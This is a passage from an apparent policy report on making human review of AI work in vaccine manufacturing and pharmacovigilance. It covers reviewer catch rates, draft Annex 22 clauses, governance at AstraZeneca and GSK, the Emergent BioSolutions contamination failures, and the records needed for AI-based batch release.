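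In a 2024 meta-analysis of experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a trial of 50 US physicians from the same year that fits this pattern. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites more favourable meta-analyses from 2026, which find that clinicians with a language model do better on average than clinicians without one, although the size of the gain varies widely and the risk of publication bias is substantial.

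A vaccine company adding a reviewer needs to know whether the reviewer improves on the model alone, which these comparisons don't measure. A reviewer can do better with the model than unaided and still not improve on the model's own results. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of an article in *JAMA*, raises the possibility that a physician's supervision sometimes makes the result less accurate. It reports that 75 per cent of studies on algorithmic advice found aversion to it, most strongly among experts, so reviewers can reject good advice as well as accept bad advice.

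Laboratory studies may also exaggerate how readily professionals copy a machine's output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients for specialist appointments. A classifier could hardly distinguish doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help. This is good evidence against wholesale copying in a working clinic, but the comparison does not show how many of the chatbot's mistakes the doctors caught.

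### Whether explanations help the reviewer

In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning made the most accurate diagnoses, 12.2 percentage points above the control group. But the model was also more accurate when it reasoned, and wrong answers given without reasoning misled the radiologists no more often than wrong answers given with it. Most other studies are less encouraging. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), nearly every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* concludes that heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the model, largely fail to reduce automation bias.

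Draft Annex 22 recommends tools that explain a model's decisions, such as heat maps. Under clauses 8.1 and 8.2, the company would record which features of the test data contributed to each decision, and somebody would review those features before approving the test results. This is a better use of an explanation than showing it to the person who checks each vial. Someone approving a camera system can look at 500 heat maps and notice that the model is responding to the edge of the label, whereas an inspector with ten seconds to check one vial will probably see only a plausible patch of colour.

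How easily the reviewer can check the output against something else seems to matter more. Automation bias increases as outputs become harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. An assessor can check an extracted vaccination date against the original report in seconds, but checking a predicted potency takes longer.

### Vial inspectors as a human baseline

Vaccine factories have long measured how well human reviewers perform, because people inspected filled vials by eye well before cameras did some of the work. Ulrich Köllisch, a consultant interviewed in Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP*, cites visual inspection as a variable process that companies already validate statistically.

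In the usual method, named after Julius Knapp, the factory assembles a set of vials, some sound and some with known defects, and trained inspectors examine each vial many times without knowing which is which. A vial's probability of detection is the share of inspections in which they reject it. By convention, a vial that people reject at least 70 per cent of the time is in the "reject zone", and a machine must reject the vials in that zone at least as reliably as the inspectors do.

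How often inspectors catch a defect depends heavily on the defect. The US Pharmacopeia's advisory chapter on visual inspection gives approximate detection rates for a single particle in clear liquid in a 10 ml vial. Inspectors almost never see a particle of 50 micrometres. They see one of 100 micrometres about 40 per cent of the time, one of 150 micrometres about 70 per cent of the time, and one of 200 micrometres or more typically over 90 per cent of the time. Many vaccines are cloudy suspensions, in which particles are harder to see, so a factory cannot use these figures and has to measure detection rates on its own product.

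Clause 4.3 of draft Annex 22, headed "No decrease" in the PIC/S text, would require manufacturers to measure how well their human inspectors perform before using AI in critical manufacturing tasks. Without this measurement, a factory cannot show that a camera performs as well as its inspectors.

If the test set contains mostly large cracks, people and camera will both score nearly 100 per cent, and the factory will learn nothing about how well either detects small particles. Too few inspections also make the estimate imprecise. If inspectors reject a vial in 35 of 50 inspections, the estimate is 70 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 56 and 81 per cent. Inspectors who know they are being tested may also be more alert than they would be at four in the morning. That would make the baseline, and so the standard for the camera, somewhat too high, which is safer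 for patients than a standard that is too low.

Other reviewers are harder to measure because nobody can put a known defect into a real deviation report the way a technician can put a glass fragment into a vial. The company first has to establish the right answers, and Clause 5.3 suggests having several experts verify these labels independently. Clause 4.3 covers only manufacturing. No comparable rule requires a safety department to measure its assessors before it buys software to help them, though doing so would be sensible.

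### Twenty errors in a thousand reports

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 side-effect reports as serious or non-serious and gets 20 of them wrong. A person reviews every classification. Because there are only two classes, a reviewer who rejects a wrong answer always gets the right one. The table shows how many of the 20 errors remain on average if reviewers catch 70 per cent or 30 per cent of them. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists departed from a wrong single diagnosis at close to the first rate and from a wrong ranked list at close to the second.

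| Review | Errors left if each reviewer catches 70% | Errors left if each reviewer catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 6 | 14 |
| Two reviewers who err independently | 1.8 | 9.8 |
| Two reviewers who miss the same errors | 6 | 14 |

A second reviewer removes more than two-thirds of the remaining errors in the best case and none in the worst. The result is likely to be closer to the worst case when both assessors see the same wrong classification on the same screen. For example, if a model makes 20 errors and the first reviewer catches 70 per cent of them, six remain. If the second reviewer catches only 30 per cent of those six, an average of 4.2 remain, whereas a company that assumed the second reviewer would also catch 70 per cent, independently of the first, would expect 1.8.

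Reviewers also change answers that were right. A reviewer who wrongly reverses 1 per cent of the 980 correct classifications adds about 10 errors. With those included, the reviewer who catches 70 per cent of the model's 20 errors leaves about 16 in total, a small improvement. The one who catches 30 per cent leaves about 24, more than if the department had accepted the model's output unread. These totals treat all errors alike. If the new errors are mostly sore arms marked as serious and the corrected ones are seizures marked as non-serious, even the weaker reviewer may be worth having.

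These catch rates are uncertain for this kind of work because errors were much more common in the studies. The advice was wrong in half the cases in the Pakistani trial, in 30 per cent of the later mammograms in Dratsch's study and in 20 to 35 per cent of Spitzer and colleagues' cases. A reviewer in the safety department would see one error in every 50 reports. After agreeing with the model 49 times, the reviewer has little reason to check the next report closely, so the catch rate may well be lower than in the studies.

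### The tool that graded deviations

The deviation-grading tool that Sachin Bhandari described in Pharmaceutical Online in November 2026 made errors that were almost impossible to notice one at a time. The table, by contrast, is based on the assumption that a reviewer who looks hard enough at a report can see the error.

The tool had learned from a sterile manufacturing site to look for words such as "sterile", so it graded some of a packaging site's deviations too low. Nobody noticed until a periodic review compared several months of grades by site. One reason may be that the quality team received each grade as part of a coherent account. The tool also prompted the person reporting the incident with a few questions and drafted the content for the corrective and preventive action, the plan for fixing the cause.

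In a vaccine company, a packaging deviation might be a pallet of cartons left unrefrigerated overnight or a label with the wrong expiry date. Either could harm people, even if the report never uses the word "sterile". If the tool grades a temperature excursion "medium" and includes a sensible plan to retrain the warehouse staff, a reviewer has no obvious reason to object.

Bhandari's account comes from one consultant and an unnamed client. It does not include the number of deviations the tool misgraded or whether any product was harmed. The account clearly shows how competent review of single items can fail, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

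Testing could have exposed the fault before anyone used the tool at the packaging site. Under clause 3.2 of the draft annex, companies should divide a model's inputs into subgroups where applicable, for example by geographical site. Under clause 5.1, they should have test data from every subgroup. Without that division, a model can satisfy clause 4.3 overall while performing badly at one site. Suppose specialists grade 92 per cent of deviations correctly at every site, while the tool grades 97 per cent correctly at a sterile site with 900 deviations and 60 per cent at a packaging site with 100. The tool's overall score would be 93.3 per cent, higher than the specialists'.

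### The case against mandatory review

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* is the best-known argument against relying on reviewers. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what oversight policies require, and that these policies cause harm by making faulty systems look acceptable and letting the organisations that chose them shift the blame to reviewers. Green would instead require an organisation to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

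*The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025), which cites Green, applies similar reasoning to software that scans for signs of stroke and alerts physicians directly. The paper argues that if physicians cannot meaningfully challenge the software's findings, those findings will in practice override their own evaluation.

Clause 3.3 of draft Annex 22 is open to this criticism because it allows for less testing of a model when a person makes the final decision. If the company then monitors the reviewer's consistency but never measures how many errors the reviewer catches, it has less evidence about the model and no evidence of how many errors the reviewer catches. Consistency is no substitute, since the quality team in Bhandari's example could have consistently approved every wrong grade. Clause 4.3 is close to what Green asks for, provided the company applies it to the model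 and reviewer together.

Human review works tolerably when the reviewer has an independent way to find the answer. Most of Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists rejected a wrong single diagnosis, and the safety professionals in the GPT-4 extraction trial corrected two or three entries per case. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore goes too far when it objects that EU regulation counts on human oversight "when there is no evidence that it actually works". Green's objection is most convincing for predictions that no reviewer can check, such as whether an antigen will protect against a virus that has not yet emerged.

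Green wrote about government agencies, which may never learn that they wrongly refused someone a benefit. A vaccine factory, by contrast, can test its inspectors by putting defective vials on the line and counting how many they find. Whether companies should keep mandatory review therefore depends largely on whether they can measure and improve how well reviewers catch errors.

### What might make review work better

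In a **blind first reading**, the reviewer records an answer before seeing the model's. Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning participants to see the AI's suggestion either before or after giving their own answer. Final accuracy did not differ between the two orders. But among physicians who also received a language model's explanation, seeing the AI first raised the share classed as "deferential" by 19 percentage points. Participants were deferential if they got every case wrong when the AI was wrong. This measure is crude because each physician saw only two or three such cases. One who ignored the AI entirely but was right 11.5 per cent of the time would still have about a three-in-four chance of counting as deferential.

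Asking reviewers to form a view before they see the AI's suggestion may make the suggestion less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when doctors saw them early but had little effect once doctors had formed a view. However, a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, found that AI improved on conventional resources whether it gave the first opinion or the second. A blind first reading is probably better at keeping reviewers' judgments independent than at improving the average decision, so it suits a few consequential choices. For a Phase 2 dose, for example, each team member could write down a preferred dose before the statistician presents the model's.

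Having reviewers read every safety report without the model would take too long. At 50 minutes each, 1,000 reports would take more than 800 hours. A random sample of 100 would take about 83 hours and provide the figures that *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends collecting: the person's first decision, the model's result and the final decision. The company can then count how often reviewers changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the model's result.

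Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, ran three experiments in which volunteers without medical training classified images of tissue by their predominant colour, with help from an AI that made systematic errors. In the first, which involved 175 students, those who read that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time followed its bad advice less than those who read that it was right 80 per cent of the time. But in the third, people who were warned and had the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked alone. The task was easy to do unaided, so the result applies best to simple checks that staff already do well, such as reading a batch number.

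*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a more elaborate warning with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each assessed six cases alongside ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings from three language models of different families. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

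This is the best direct evidence for any of the remedies, and a safety department could copy the idea cheaply. The effect may be smaller in practice because the researchers inserted the errors, and other models may detect a planted error more easily than one they would also have made. If all the models were trained on similar reports, the light could be green for exactly the cases that need attention.

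**Seeded errors.** A supervisor secretly adds cases with known mistakes to the reviewer's queue and counts how many the reviewer catches. Most of the experiments above used planted errors, which shows that this method measures reviewers well. They did not test whether planting errors in routine work makes reviewers more careful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including cases with known mistakes in overseers' training, and the poor results of the trained physicians in Pakistan suggest that overseers should practise on such cases as well as hear about them.

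A company could test a reviewer with only 20 planted errors, requiring them to catch at least 11. Someone who catches 70 per cent of errors on average would fail about one time in 20, and someone who catches 30 per cent would pass about one time in 60. The planted reports must look like real ones, and staff must remove them before they reach the safety database, where a false report of a death could distort a search for new side effects. Planting 20 errors in 1,000 reports also doubles the number of errors in the queue, which may make reviewers more alert.

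In sampling, a second person re-examines a random selection of reviewed outputs, ideally without seeing the earlier answers. This estimates the error rate but removes few errors. If a good reviewer leaves six errors in a month's 1,000 reports, a sample of 100 has a 47 per cent chance of including at least one. If a poor reviewer leaves 14, the chance is 77 per cent. One month's sample can therefore hardly distinguish the two. Over ten months, the samples should contain about six and 14 errors respectively, which distinguishes the reviewers better but is slow.

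**Rotation.** Moving reviewers between products or sites might stop them from getting used to one model's typical output. None of these trials tested this, so the case for it rests on reasoning. Rotation could have helped with the deviation tool by bringing onto the central team someone from the packaging site who remembered grading similar incidents as high. It could also do harm by replacing a reviewer who knows a product's unusual failures with one who does not. Rotation cannot make reviewers independent if each of them sees the model's answer first.

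**Trend review** is supported only by Bhandari's single case, but it is the only remedy in this group known to have exposed a fault that item-by-item review had missed in real pharmaceutical work. Its main weakness is delay. If 10 per cent of deviations at comparable sites are high-risk, a site with none among its first ten would be unremarkable, because that would happen by chance about 35 per cent of the time. The chance of none among 30 is about 4 per cent, but a small site might take a year to record that many, and a faulty tool would be misgrading them all that time.

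An unusual pattern is also only a reason to investigate, because packaging might really be less risky than filling vials. To find out, specialists would regrade some of the site's deviations without seeing the tool's grades. The two methods complement each other, since the trend review identifies which deviations to sample and the blind regrading shows whether the model or the site explains the difference.

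## Independent internal review

Somebody discovered the deviation tool's wrong grades by comparing one site with another, which was not the job of anyone approving the grades. Internal review of this kind examines a model, or a company's use of it, as a whole, while oversight of single outputs involves tasks such as correcting one side-effect report or rechecking one vial. Internal reviewers mostly have only the powers their company gives them, whereas outside inspectors from the FDA and its counterparts can enforce the law. A review by an audit firm that the company hires still counts as internal, because the company sets the firm's task, pays it and receives its report.

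### What makes a reviewer independent

In the earlier example, a vaccine factory wants to replace its slow potency test with a model's prediction. The data scientists have spent a year on the model and the production manager wants faster release, so somebody else has to judge whether the model is good enough. That reviewer's independence depends on their reporting line, incentives, access to data and power to stop work.

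The reporting line determines who can promote, overrule or dismiss the reviewer. A reviewer who works for the production manager may approve the model to avoid conflict. Moving the reviewer to another department helps only if the head of that department is not also responsible for production output.

Incentives can bias a reviewer even when the reporting line is good. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to approve a model, as does a consultant who hopes for another contract. If managers blame reviewers for bad approvals but never for delays, reviewers have a reason to reject good models.

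The reviewer needs the data, including the batches the developers excluded and the tests that went badly. A reviewer who sees only the developers' slides can check whether the slides make sense, but not whether they match the data.

If a reviewer has the power to stop work, nobody may use the model until the reviewer agrees. The power to recommend is weaker, but it can be nearly as effective if an executive who rejects a recommendation has to give the board written reasons.

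Few reviewers have all of this. An outside auditor doesn't depend on the production manager but may know little about potency tests, while a scientist from the next laboratory understands the data but is friendly with the developers. Companies therefore tend to use several review bodies.

### Who can review, and what each body may decide

| Body | What it may decide | Main limit on its independence or reach |
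|---|---|---|
| Business team that owns the model | Proposes the use, describes the model and can withdraw it at any time | Wants the model to succeed |
| AI governance or risk committee | Approves, restricts or refuses higher-risk uses and sets company-wide rules | Members may vote on projects that their own departments need |
| Quality unit | Approves or rejects GMP procedures, materials and batches, including those that depend on AI | Covers manufacturing only |
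| Internal audit | Chooses what to examine and reports what it finds | Usually cannot stop a project |
| Board | Decides how much risk the company accepts, settles disputes and can replace executives | Depends on what others tell it |

The quality unit is the only internal review body that gets its powers from medicines law. Its duties include clearing AI output, which the FDA stressed in the Purolea letter. The other bodies have only the authority the company gives them in writing. The quality unit never reviews a model that helps choose a Phase 2 dose, so unless a committee has the power to reject the model, the team that built it may be the only one to review it.

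The team would propose how to use the potency model, and the committee would grade the risk of that use, probably as high. The committee might allow the model to run alongside the existing test for a year. The quality unit would decide whether to change the release procedure. Internal audit would later check whether the factory had met the committee's conditions. Internal audit should not approve the model, because it would then be auditing its own decision. If the heads of production and quality disagreed, the dispute would go to the chief executive and, if necessary, to the board.

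Boards rarely look at individual models and don't need to. GSK's *Responsible business* describes a common arrangement in which the board, supported by an audit and risk committee, oversees risk management and internal control and decides how much risk the company will accept. An AI committee should be able to take a serious disagreement to such a body without needing permission from the executive it disagrees with.

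### Keeping test data away from the developers

Draft Annex 22 contains one specific rule on independence. Under clause 6.5 of the PIC/S text, manufacturers should keep staff who have had access to a model's test data out of its training and validation. "Validation" is used here in the machine-learning sense of tuning a model during development, not in the usual GMP sense.

The rule guards against a mistake that an honest engineer could make. For example, an engineer might see the vials set aside for testing an inspection camera, remember that many have hairline cracks near the neck, and add more examples of neck cracks to the training set. The camera would then score well on the test, although it might be no better at finding the defects that occur in production.

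Repeated testing has a similar effect, even if nobody looks at the vials. Suppose developers build 20 versions of a camera model, each of which truly catches 90 per cent of defects, and test them on the same 200 defective vials. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will typically score about 94 per cent by luck. Under clause 6.3, the company should therefore record which data it used for testing, when and how many times. An independent reviewer should ask for that record before looking at the score.

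Small companies may not have enough people to keep the two groups apart. Clause 6.5 lets them pair a person who might have seen the test data with a colleague who has not, which is known as the four-eyes principle. The colleague can prevent open copying of test data into the training set but, having never seen the test vials, cannot tell whether the suggestion to add neck cracks comes from long experience or from the test. Collecting fresh vials after training, which clause 6.1 also allows, is safer if the factory can afford it.

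Alstrup (2021), a Danish medicines inspector, asked in the draft list *Questions to critical GxP AI/ML applications* who had taken part in training, validation and testing, and what evidence showed that no test data had been used earlier.

Clause 6.5 separates people only by which data they have seen. It requires no other independence, so the tester and the developer could share a manager and a bonus for launching on time. The rule would also be hard to apply to a general-purpose language model, whose maker may not disclose the training data. The draft excludes such models from critical manufacturing tasks, but that could change. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop* reports that a consultation suggested some support for allowing them, and that the agency then gathered expert evidence for the final text at a meeting in summer 2026.

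### What AstraZeneca and GSK do

The best-documented company review, at AstraZeneca, is now five years old. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) describes a 12-month study of the company as it prepared for and underwent an audit of its AI governance. AstraZeneca had published ethics principles for data and AI in November 2020 and let each business area decide how to apply them. At company level, it created an AI resolution board to review high-risk uses and an internal consultancy to advise project teams.

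AstraZeneca's internal audit function coordinated the audit in late 2021, and an outside professional services firm carried it out. The work took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of employees' time, equal to roughly four people working full time. The auditors examined the company's overall arrangements and looked at selected projects in depth. They interviewed decision-makers and read sample documents, but did not test any model or examine source code or datasets. One employee complained, "I don't see what this has to do with AI".

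The auditors were independent of the project teams but had limited access to information. AstraZeneca had no full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to identify projects to examine closely. This arrangement would have let managers hide bad projects, though nobody has suggested that they did. For purchased systems, neither the company nor the auditors could fully see how the supplier had trained the model. One participant who was asked about a system's training data had tried and failed to obtain it.

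An audit like this can establish whether a company has procedures and follows them. Preparing for one can also prompt change. As AstraZeneca's audit approached, managers talked to their teams about the principles, and business areas had a reason to develop ways to show that they followed them. But parts of the company were still unaware of the main compliance document during the audit. AstraZeneca also uses language software to prioritise side-effect reports, and interviews would not reveal how many serious reports it ranks too low. Mökander and Floridi did not try to measure whether the audit changed how any AI system behaved.

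Staff also argued about what counted as AI. Some managers and statisticians warned that a broad definition would add paperwork to methods the industry had used for years. AstraZeneca responded with examples. The rules covered an automated test that sorted patients into the arms of a trial, but not an ordinary statistical test in a data analysis. This approach would make it easier to classify the Cambridge team's family-tree software, which may or may not be AI, because the company would ask what decisions the output is used to make.

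Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*, recommend adding AI checks to existing quality and purchasing procedures instead of building a separate system. They also want the same requirements for purchased and in-house models, since managers could otherwise outsource their riskiest projects to avoid the checks. Three of the five authors worked for AstraZeneca, which also funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, so their advice is best read as that of well-informed insiders. Using existing procedures is sensible because a vaccine manufacturer already has a quality unit that inspectors know, and a new ethics committee with no link to it could easily approve a model without the unit's knowledge.

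GSK describes its own, more recent system in techUK's *Robust AI Governance as a Path to Organisational Resilience* (2025). Every AI tool the company buys or builds needs an Accountability Report. The project's business owner answers questions about benefits, harms, fairness, unsupported uses and the data behind the model. A panel of experts from the division then recommends approval or, in rare cases, suspension or termination. Panels include people who know the field in question, such as safety monitoring or clinical operations. An AI Governance Council oversees the process and makes the final decision.

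Teams must update the report after major changes, and all AI must also appear in a register. Auditors could use such a register to choose projects themselves, which AstraZeneca's auditors could not do in 2021.

The panel knows the project well but is somewhat less independent as a result, because it belongs to the same division and starts from a report that the owner wrote. Independent review therefore depends largely on the council. GSK's *Our position on Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) lists the council's sponsors as leadership team members representing Digital & Technology and Legal & Compliance. The technology function has an interest in seeing AI adopted, so the legal and compliance sponsor needs enough authority to resist it.

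These documents describe a procedure but give no results, such as how many projects the panels have refused or how long a review takes. The 2024 position commits GSK to making its AI processes, data and algorithms "open to audit" but reports no audit. An even more general opinion piece by GSK's AI leaders, Branson, Vandersluis and England, calls for human accountability and top-down governance without explaining who at GSK can stop a project.

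EFPIA's *AI across the medicines lifecycle*, an industry report based on interviews, recommends that companies and regulators share more examples of AI use and governance. Outsiders would learn more from an anonymised list of projects that a committee had refused or restricted, with reasons, than from another set of principles.

### The contamination at Emergent BioSolutions

A company can have every review body in the table and still ignore what they find. Emergent BioSolutions made the active ingredients of both the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccines at its Bayview plant in Baltimore. The plant had a quality unit, its customers audited it and government agencies inspected it, yet it lost hundreds of millions of doses to problems that did not involve AI.

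The fullest account is *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a staff report from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, written for two Democratic committee chairs in the US House of Representatives. The staff had a political interest in criticising the previous administration's contract, but they relied heavily on the companies' emails and on briefings from the FDA and both customers.

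Several people and agencies warned early about problems at Emergent's Bayview plant. In April 2020 BARDA, the US agency that funds medicines for emergencies, found "inadequate quality unit oversight" there. In June the FDA told Emergent that it did not consider the plant ready for commercial operations. The company's head of manufacturing wrote privately of having warned senior executives for years about its quality systems. In July Emergent signed final agreements worth $482 million with Johnson & Johnson and $174 million with AstraZeneca. In September the plant's senior director of quality circulated a preparation document that read "Our risk is high!" On 16 November an outside consultant told Emergent that some of its work did not comply with GMP. Three days later, Johnson & Johnson's executives agreed to go ahead with manufacturing, although their own compliance director had raised concerns.

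In March 2021 Johnson & Johnson, a customer of the Bayview plant, tested a batch made there and got an abnormal result. Further testing showed that the batch was contaminated with material from the AstraZeneca vaccine, which the plant's own controls had not detected.

The FDA then inspected the plant and issued a report on 20 April, which the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis published among its exhibits. Such reports record inspectors' observations and are not final findings by the agency. The first of the nine observations was that Emergent had not thoroughly investigated unexplained discrepancies. The company suspected a batch of growth medium, but its investigation had not considered the operator who weighed the ingredients. Badge records and security footage showed that the operator had been in the other vaccine's production area that day. Another employee had entered both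 areas on 19 days but recorded only one shower. Emergent had these records all along, but its investigators had not looked at them.

The quality unit had some power to stop work. In February 2021, yellow "hold" tags marked two containers of Johnson & Johnson material with a possible quality problem. About an hour before FDA inspectors toured the area, employees removed the tags, and they put them back that evening. A consultant concluded that they did this to avoid drawing the inspectors' attention. The plant's senior director of quality and two other quality managers knew the tags were gone. Formally separating quality from production achieves little when quality managers go along with hiding a problem.

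High turnover probably made it harder for quality staff to resist pressure. The senior director of quality at Bayview changed twice between August 2020 and April 2021, and Emergent's head of quality changed twice between November 2020 and October 2021. Emergent also had financial incentives to favour production. Johnson & Johnson's contract paid $2.5 million a batch in the first year, and AstraZeneca reported paying more than $21 million for 18 batches that failed or that Emergent abandoned. Emergent gave its senior executives millions of dollars in raises and bonuses during the same period.

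Emergent's problems went beyond a lack of independence. The company told the government that most of its temporary staff had little or no pharmaceutical experience, and inspectors saw peeling paint and workers dragging unsealed bags of medical waste through the warehouse. A braver quality unit could not have trained the workforce in a month, but it could have refused to start until the workers were trained.

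Outsiders did no better at stopping production in time. Both customers and two government agencies had identified serious faults, but each let the work continue until contamination forced a halt in April 2021. In an epidemic, even the people whose job is to refuse doses want them. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for vaccines, told congressional staff "Shame on us" for assuming that Emergent's experience would be enough.

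After the inspection, Emergent promised a Quality Enhancement Plan with better contamination controls before new production began. Manufacturing resumed in August 2021. By summer 2022, another 225 million doses had proved unusable, bringing the total to about 525 million, according to *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2022). About 60 million of the total had expired in quarantine. EU inspectors who audited the plant in early 2022 found that contamination was still not under control.

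The same thing could happen with the potency model. A reviewer might point out that the developers tested it only on strong batches. The executives might agree, promise a further test and release the next batch in the meantime. To prevent this, the company needs a rule that suspends use of the model after a serious warning until a named person either fixes the problem or overrules the reviewer in writing.

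### Biological safety and misuse

A model that designs antigens can pass every accuracy test and still produce a design that nobody should make. A developer should not leave the review of that risk to the AI governance committee, whose members may understand biased data but know very little about pathogens.

Many universities and companies already have a biosafety committee of biologists and safety specialists, who judge whether a laboratory can safely contain what it plans to make. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health has long required these committees at institutions it funds to include at least two outsiders, so that some members have no stake in the research. Reviewing for misuse means judging whether the results, or the design tool itself, could help someone cause deliberate harm. This requires people with security experience, whom the biosafety committee may have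 to bring in.

These reviewers should see AI-generated designs before anyone orders the DNA or makes the protein, while the project is still easy to stop. Review should come earlier if a team wants to alter a whole virus that can reproduce, or to predict how a virus might change. The results could themselves be sensitive, so the committee should see the plan before anyone runs the model. The team should return to the committee if the goal changes, and before it publishes sensitive results or releases the model to others.

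Most vaccine antigens need much less attention. A fragment of a norovirus protein cannot cause an infection, so the committee could give the project a standing approval with written limits. Whoever checks the AI agents' weekly designs could then refer anything outside those limits to the committee. Many DNA suppliers also screen orders for dangerous sequences, which is a useful outside check, but they see only the sequence and may not know the project's purpose.

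Small laboratories may have no suitable committee. A funder can make review a condition of its grants and pay for access to another institution's reviewers. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development in many countries, is well placed to do this.

### Whether committees slow urgent work

The objection to all these bodies is that they take time and leave nobody clearly answerable. Delay can lead to deaths. Mökander and Floridi point out that excessive red tape could hold back AI that detects how patients respond to a treatment, so waiting is not always the safe choice for a company. If a committee meets once a month, a request waits two weeks on average, and six if the committee sends it back once for more evidence. In an epidemic, a safety department that needs a sorting model cannot wait that long. Committees can also spread blame so widely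 that each member feels little of it.

Written decision rights and time limits would address much of this. Two named reviewers could decide urgent requests within two working days and approve a model for a month under stated conditions, and the full committee would review the approval afterwards. Other members would give advice under their own names, but one person would make and sign the decision. If the deadline passed, a low-risk use could go ahead automatically. A high-risk use would pass to a named executive, who would have to decide, since a batch should never be released just because nobody responded.

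But Emergent had decision rights too. Its contracts required GMP, and the law gave its quality unit the authority to reject batches. Faster committees would not have prevented the losses there, because the people with the power to stop the work either did not use it or agreed to continue.

A company therefore has to make overruling a reviewer more uncomfortable than listening to one. It can require an executive who overrules a reviewer to record the objection, the reason for proceeding and the deadline for fixing the fault, and to send a copy to the board's audit committee. It can also require the board's consent before anyone dismisses the head of quality. Neither rule would delay an urgent project by more than about an hour. At Emergent, these rules would have brought the consultant's warning of 16 November to the board, along with the name of any executive who decided to continue.

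## Validation, records and change control

Suppose a factory releases a vaccine batch because a model predicted that it was strong enough, and eight months later a routine test of stored samples finds it too weak. Investigators need to know what the model predicted, from which data, and what the person who approved the batch knew at the time. If the factory has since retrained the model and recorded only that the batch passed, they cannot tell whether the approver ignored a warning, trusted a faulty sensor or made a sound decision about a batch that later deteriorated. Accountability requires an explanation of the decision, which nobody can give if the prediction cannot be reconstructed. A careless approver can then escape blame, because the records that would have cleared a careful one are missing.

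### The record of one potency result

The table shows the records the factory should keep, filled in for a hypothetical batch. The laboratory expresses potency as a percentage of a reference standard, and a batch needs at least 70 per cent for release.

| What to keep | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data source | Production database, batch 0417, bioreactor 2 and purification line, 2–19 March 2026 |
| Model version | Potency model 3.1, approved 12 January 2026. The file is identical to the approved copy |
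| Settings | "Pass" only if the whole 95 per cent prediction interval is above 70; "fail" only if all of it is below 70; otherwise "undecided" |
| Input | 24 process measurements, stored as the model received them. One missing oxygen reading, replaced by the average of its neighbours |
| Output | Predicted potency 82 per cent; result "undecided" |
| Confidence score | 95 per cent prediction interval from 68 to 96 |
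| Reviewer's action | Name, quality control specialist, 20 March 2026, 09:35. Did not use the prediction; ordered the laboratory potency test |
| Reason | "Interval crosses the limit. The growth medium comes from a new supplier, and only two training batches used it" |

The settings belong in the record because they can change the result without any change to the model. If the factory had compared only the central estimate with the limit, version 3.1 would have passed this batch on the same data. The stored input has to include any corrections, because software often fills gaps or rescales readings before they reach the model, and the raw sensor file may then give a different prediction. A computer can automatically log everything in the table except the reason, which only the reviewer knows and has to write down.

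The information may also be scattered. In *Empowering next-generation pharmaceutical development and quality assurance with AI*, a commentary on vaccine manufacturing, O'Neill and Wang (2026) call data silos the biggest technical barrier to adopting AI, because quality, supply chain, clinical and manufacturing departments usually hold their data separately. Here the growth medium's supplier might appear only in the purchasing system, so the reviewer would need access to that system to give the reason in the table.

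Draft Annex 22 does not list what to keep for each routine result. Clause 7.4 of the PIC/S text is stricter about testing and would require the manufacturer to keep the test data, the log of who had access to them and, where relevant, the physical objects used in the test. Until the annex takes effect, manufacturers must follow the existing Annex 11 on computerised systems, which does not single out any technology, as the software vendor Scilife explains. The Commission is revising that annex too. According to GMP Publishing, the new draft strengthens requirements for supplier oversight and audit trails, the automatic logs of who changed a record and when.

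### From intended use to change control

The draft annex covers models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A model that replaces a potency test falls into this category, so it would have to be static (it does not keep learning during use) and deterministic (identical inputs give identical outputs).

Validation begins with an expert in the process describing the model's intended use, the data it will receive, including rare variations, and its known limitations. For the potency model, the description would name the vaccine, the bioreactors and the suppliers of growth medium. ISPE (2025), the pharmaceutical engineering society, worried in its comments on the draft that the phrase "in-depth knowledge of the process" would confine AI to established processes. That restriction would matter in an epidemic, when a manufacturer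 may have made only a dozen batches of a new vaccine.

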